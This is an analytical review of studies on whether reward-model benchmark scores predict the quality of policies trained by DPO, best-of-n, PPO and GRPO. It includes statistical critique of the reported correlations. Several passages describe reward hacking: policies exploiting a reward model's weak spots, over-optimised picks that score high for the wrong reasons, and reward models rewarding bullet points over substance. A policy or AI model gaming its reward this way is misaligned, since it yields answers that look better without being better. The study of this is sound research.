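| Reward model | Agreement with Arena votes | Arena score of its policy |
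|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *(starting model, no DPO)* | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

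Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Four of the nine reward models produced policies no better than the starting model, although all nine were well regarded and had done well on RewardBench. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, so it would win about 55% of head-to-head votes between them.

Frick and colleagues tried many ways of scoring the reward models and found that plain agreement with the Arena votes best predicted the policies' scores. They report a correlation of 0.77, and the overall agreement figures in the table give about 0.71. With only nine models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Much of the correlation also comes from the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers built. Without those two, the table's correlation falls to about 0.28.

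The exceptions are quite large. Skywork's Llama-based model agreed with voters 3 points more often than OffsetBias did, but the policy trained with it scored 24 points lower. OffsetBias agreed with voters slightly less often than a baseline that favours the longer answer, which matched 59.8% of votes.

Some measures that might reassure a developer predicted the policy's score poorly. The votes compare 20 chatbots, so each reward model's choices imply a ranking of them. How closely this ranking matched the voters' own had almost no correlation with the policy's score. The Gemma-based Skywork model ranked the chatbots nearly as voters did (a rank correlation of 0.95) but picked the preferred answer in only 56.6% of individual votes, and its policy didn't improve. With more than a thousand votes per chatbot, a small but consistent lean towards stronger chatbots is enough to rank them correctly.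 That lean helps much less in choosing among 16 answers from the same model, which is the choice DPO learned from here.

A reward model's weak spots seemed to predict policy quality better than its average score. Frick and colleagues put the scores for six kinds of prompt on a common scale and used a score near the bottom of each reward model's range. This raised the correlation for agreement from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any subject on which its reward model is weak. That is plausible, but nine models are too few to distinguish the two correlations, and the researchers chose the best cut-off after trying the whole range.

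RewardBench scores correlated negatively with policy quality among reward models the researchers had deliberately picked for their high scores. Small differences near the top of that benchmark mean little, and a sample that included poor reward models might have given a positive correlation. The result therefore doesn't mean that a higher RewardBench score makes a reward model worse.

The set-up also favoured the Arena measure, because Arena users supplied the benchmark's labels, most of the prompts for DPO and the final verdicts. A reward model that had learned their tastes had an advantage at every stage. If those tastes include a liking for length or formatting, part of that advantage doesn't reflect quality. The researchers recalculated the policies' scores, controlling for length and Markdown formatting. Their ranking barely changed, and the correlations for human agreement fell slightly.

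### What the verifiable questions add

The second part of the benchmark uses questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. For each question, one language model generates 32 answers, and the reward model must identify the correct ones. Accuracy on this part predicted policy scores less well than agreement with voters did (about 0.60, going by the published averages), but controlling for style didn't weaken the relationship.

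These questions can also reveal over-optimisation before anyone trains a policy. Researchers can plot how often the reward model's top choice is correct as the number of answers it chooses from rises from 1 to 32. If the curve rises and then falls, the reward model is picking out answers that score high for the wrong reasons. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its choices were correct 56.5% of the time at the best number of answers for each test set, but only 46.2% with all 32. Athene-RM-70B's accuracy fell less, from 63.3% to 60.5%.

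InternLM2-7B-Reward nonetheless produced the third-best policy, so this warning sign didn't predict a poor policy under DPO. Frick and colleagues think such measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation. A developer with a mixed-label model and a human-trained reference could plot both models' curves without buying human labels. If only the mixed-label model's curve turns down, that model has a weakness that pairwise accuracy may miss.

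### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues found a much stronger relationship for best-of-n. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to write 16 answers to each prompt in seven public tests covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and general chat. They then had 113 reward models choose among the answers and scored the chosen answers as the language model's output. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test result. Scores on the benchmark's Factuality questions correlated most strongly, and scores on its mathematics questions were especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

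Best-of-16 is the use of a reward model most similar to the benchmark. In both, the reward model picks one answer from a short list, and most of the seven tests count how often the pick is correct. Best-of-16 also keeps the policy close to its starting point, with a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 by the formula that Gao and colleagues use.

Two choices probably raised the correlation. The 113 reward models had a wide range of scores, which makes any relationship easier to see, and the answers came from a fairly weak language model. When the researchers tried stronger language models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, too many of the 16 answers were already correct for the choice among them to matter much. Results on different tests then no longer correlated even with one another. A developer whose policy is already good should therefore expect a correlation below 0.87, because a better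 reward model has less to improve.

### Seventeen PPO runs

The results were very different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO from Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their own reward models and averaged the resulting policies' scores over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version of it trained with DPO scored 60.3. The DPO version used the same preference data that many of these reward models were trained on.

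Nine of the reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, a wide range for that benchmark, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest-scoring produced one that scored 59.8. Three more reward models were trained on reversed labels, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The last five had a different starting model than the policy or were trained on different prompts. They had some of the best benchmark scores, from 65.6 to 72.9, but their policies scored only 54.5 to 58.5.

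The correlation across these 17 runs depends almost entirely on which reward models one includes. The table shows this for four benchmarks, using the published scores.

| Benchmark | All 17 | Without the 3 trained on reversed labels | The 9 well-matched models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
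| Agreement with Arena votes | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |

The positive correlations in the first column come mostly from a single ruined policy, the one at 38.0. With the reversed-label models removed, the correlations are driven mainly by the five mismatched models, which have high benchmark scores but produced poor policies. The nine well-matched models show no clear correlation. With only nine models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

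The same 17 reward models behave differently under best-of-16, where their RewardBench 2 scores correlate with the results at 0.92, and still at 0.66 after removing the three reversed-label models. Since only the use of the reward models changes here, the optimiser accounts for a good part of the difference between a correlation of 0.87 and none.

The choice of final policy may have hidden some of the differences between reward models in the PPO results. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training) from several training settings. This is a fair measure of how good a policy the reward model can produce, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that peaks and then collapses from one that improves steadily and stays good. Anyone who trains for a fixed number of steps, with no reliable way to spot the peak, would see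 larger differences.

The Arena column is a useful check on Frick and colleagues' result because it applies their preferred measure to other policies. Their nine reward models ranged over 10 points of agreement with voters, while the nine well-matched ones here ranged over only 4, from 59.5% to 63.5%, which makes any link to policy quality harder to detect. The judging also differs, since voters respond to tone and presentation, while most of the tests used here reward a correct answer. A reward model trained on preferences can improve a policy's tone and presentation without making its answers more accurate.

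### Reward models from a different starting point

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results of the five mismatched reward models to differences in starting model and training prompts. Three of the five started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Although both models descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training, policies trained with these three reward models gained at most 2.3 points over the starting policy, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the well-matched ones. The other two reward models started from the same model as the policy but had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO, and their policies gained 2.9 and 4.4 points. The gap caused by different starting models persisted when the researchers reran PPO with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

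A separate experiment may explain part of this. The researchers had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, then ranked the scores. Each family of reward models tended to rank answers from its own family higher than other reward models did, even after the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards a Llama style of answer, which would use up training effort without making the answers more correct. The experiment didn't test whether this happens, and the preference was slight.

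Mismatched reward models don't always fail. The three Llama-based ones gave the best results of all 17 under best-of-16, where they chose among answers that Tulu had already written. In the Arena experiment, the Llama-based Skywork model, from the policy's own family, didn't improve the policy, while the unrelated InternLM2-7B-Reward improved it by 26 points. That experiment used DPO on the policy's own answers, so the reward models again only had to choose among existing text. Lineage seems to matter most when the reward model's scores guide how the policy writes new answers, though three reward models are little evidence for a general rule.

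A fair comparison requires more than starting the mixed-label model and its reference from the same network. If that network is a poor match for the policy, the policies trained with them may both barely improve, and the tie would be weak evidence about the labels. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of its finished weights. For this comparison, that means training both reward models from the policy's own starting model.

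Prompt mismatch is a particular risk for mixtures because the human labels often cover one set of prompts and the AI labels another. If PPO uses prompts like the human-labelled ones, most of the mixed-label model's training data has the kind of mismatch that went with weaker policies. The human-trained reference has the same mismatch because it is trained on the same pairs. The developer would then find that the two reward models match, even though both are poorly suited to training the policy. A small model trained only on the original human-labelled pairs might do better than either.

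### Equal scores and a collapsed policy

Two reward models with nearly equal benchmark accuracy can train policies of very different quality, so the nine flat PPO results don't show that any decent reward model will do. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning and then name the better answer. On three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% of pairs, and RRM-32B on 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The researchers used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same reinforcement learning set-up. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B fell sharply.

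The researchers looked for the cause in the written reasoning. In one of their examples, about a user who froze during a presentation, a reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but the reason it gives is that the reply uses bullet points. They call this spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasoning doesn't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's were spurious. A policy trained on verdicts like the one in the example would learn to add bullet points.

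They then counted a verdict as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. This stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

The contrast is weaker than those figures suggest. The correlations seem to rest on about seven reward models, and the researchers publish policy averages for only six, leaving out RRM-32B. Among those six, ordinary accuracy correlates with policy quality at about 0.81 on HelpSteer3 and about 0.65 on the other two benchmarks, so most of its poor result appears to come from the one policy that collapsed. The researchers also created the stricter score themselves and designed two of the reward models to do well on it. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations (or, for HelpSteer3, compiled them) and judged whether the reasoning matched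 them.

Still, the collapse is the outcome a developer most wants to rule out, and three benchmarks did not reveal it. Qwen3-14B's close relation to the policy model may have contributed to the collapse. The stricter score can't be applied directly to an ordinary reward model, which writes no reasoning to check. The nearest equivalent is to test the reward model on pairs like those in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

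One comparison among the six published policies bears more closely on label quality. It uses Qwen3-8B as the reward model, before and after training it to match preference labels. The training raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the average score of the resulting policy fell from 58.1 to 57.6.

The average combines changes in opposite directions. On two tests of open-ended chat, the policy from the trained reward model scored 84.3 and 53.1, against 79.4 and 46.6 for the other policy. On a 2025 mathematics competition it scored 58.3 against 64.8, a gap of about two problems out of 30. The more accurate reward model had produced a policy that was better at chat and perhaps worse at mathematics. Whether a mixed-label model matches its reference can likewise depend on which tests go into the average.

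### Changing only the reward model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *EnGRICH*. They trained several generative reward models from the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using different training methods. They then used each of four of these reward models to train a copy of the same Qwen3-4B policy, with the same prompts and 100 steps of GRPO, a method related to PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

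The reward models' training data resembles a mix of human and AI labels. Of its 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 come with comments in which people explain their judgments. The method the paper is named after learns from those comments what a sound critique should mention, then applies that to the other 48,000 pairs. The table shows each reward model's average over seven benchmarks and its policy's results on three tests.

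| How the reward model learned | Average on reward-model benchmarks | IFEval (instructions followed) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (hard chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *(starting policy)* | | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Correct verdicts only, all pairs | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO: human comments, 12,000 pairs | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF: human comments, all pairs | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
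| EnGRICH: human comments, all pairs | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark average produced the best policy on all three tests, and the one with the lowest average produced the worst. This is decent evidence that benchmark scores help predict policy quality when everything else stays the same. Although the reward model and the policy came from different model families, the policies still improved on both chat tests, so the mismatch didn't prevent learning.

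The other three reward models are within 0.8 points of one another on the benchmarks, and their policies are within 0.9 points on every test, in an order that changes from test to test. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a score near 84% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and Li and colleagues don't report variation between training runs. This is too little evidence to rank the three. Even the winner's 3-point lead on IFEval would need repeated runs to confirm, and the researchers were testing their own method.

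The first two rows are relevant to a developer with few human labels. RC-GRPO can learn only from pairs with human comments, so it used a fifth of the data. The reward model that learned from all 60,000 pairs but ignored the comments scored 0.8 points higher on the benchmarks and produced policies that were 0.2 to 0.3 points better. The extra 48,000 pairs thus made very little measurable difference. This isn't a clean test of AI labels, since the added pairs have a mixture of human and AI labels and the two methods used the comments differently. But it shows how small the differences can be in the comparison a developer with mixed labels has to make.

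### What a correlation can say about two close models

A developer with one mixed-label model and one reference isn't choosing among 113 reward models. Suppose RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87 holds for the full range of models, and the developer's candidates have scores that spread only a fraction u as widely. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it stays the same size, the correlation among the candidates is

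r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.87, the correlation falls to about 0.40 with a quarter of the spread and about 0.17 with a tenth. The benchmark is as good as before, but the differences it could detect have shrunk while everything else that affects the policy still varies as much.

Across the nine reward models in the Arena experiment, each extra point of agreement with voters went with about 4 extra points of Arena score, and policies' scores typically fell about 13 points from the fitted line. If a mixed-label model agrees with voters 2 points less often than its reference, the line predicts that its policy will score about 8 points lower and win 49% of head-to-head votes against the reference's policy. But the actual difference between two policies typically varies by about 19 points around the prediction, so the less accurate reward model would still produce the better policy about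 one time in three. If the two reward models were equally accurate, their policies could still differ by up to about 37 points in either direction, which corresponds to a win rate between 45% and 55%. That uncertainty is as large as the 5-point margin in the earlier example of a non-inferiority test on win rates, and narrowing it would require direct votes between the two policies.

A mixed-label model and its reference probably produce policies that are closer together, on average, than this calculation suggests. The nine reward models differed in network, size, training data and developer, all of which add to the scatter, whereas a mixed-label model and its reference share nearly everything except the labels. But a consistent habit of the AI judge can still change the policy without changing the reward model's accuracy. The correlations above don't show how large this effect is, and nobody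 has measured it across many such pairs.

Measuring the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality would require training many policies. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 reward models, each with its own policy. Nine models give that chance only if the true correlation is 0.82 or higher. Testing directly whether one mixed-label model matches one reference would take less work. It needs just two policies, or perhaps ten if each recipe gets five runs, and about 620 votes between them.

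Benchmark scores are still useful before that comparison. They would have ruled out all three reward models trained on reversed labels, which scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, while the well-matched models all scored at least 49.8. A developer can also use the scores to narrow a long list of mixtures, such as 20 versions with different weights on the AI labels, as long as they keep several of the top scorers, because the PPO results were so flat that the highest-scoring version may well not produce the best policy.

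During the final runs, the developer should save checkpoints and evaluate both policies at several points. If the mixed-label policy reaches the same peak as the reference policy but then declines while the reference policy holds steady, the two will match when compared at their best checkpoints but not after the same large number of steps. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the developer can find the peak in practice, which takes human votes or tests that neither reward model has influenced.
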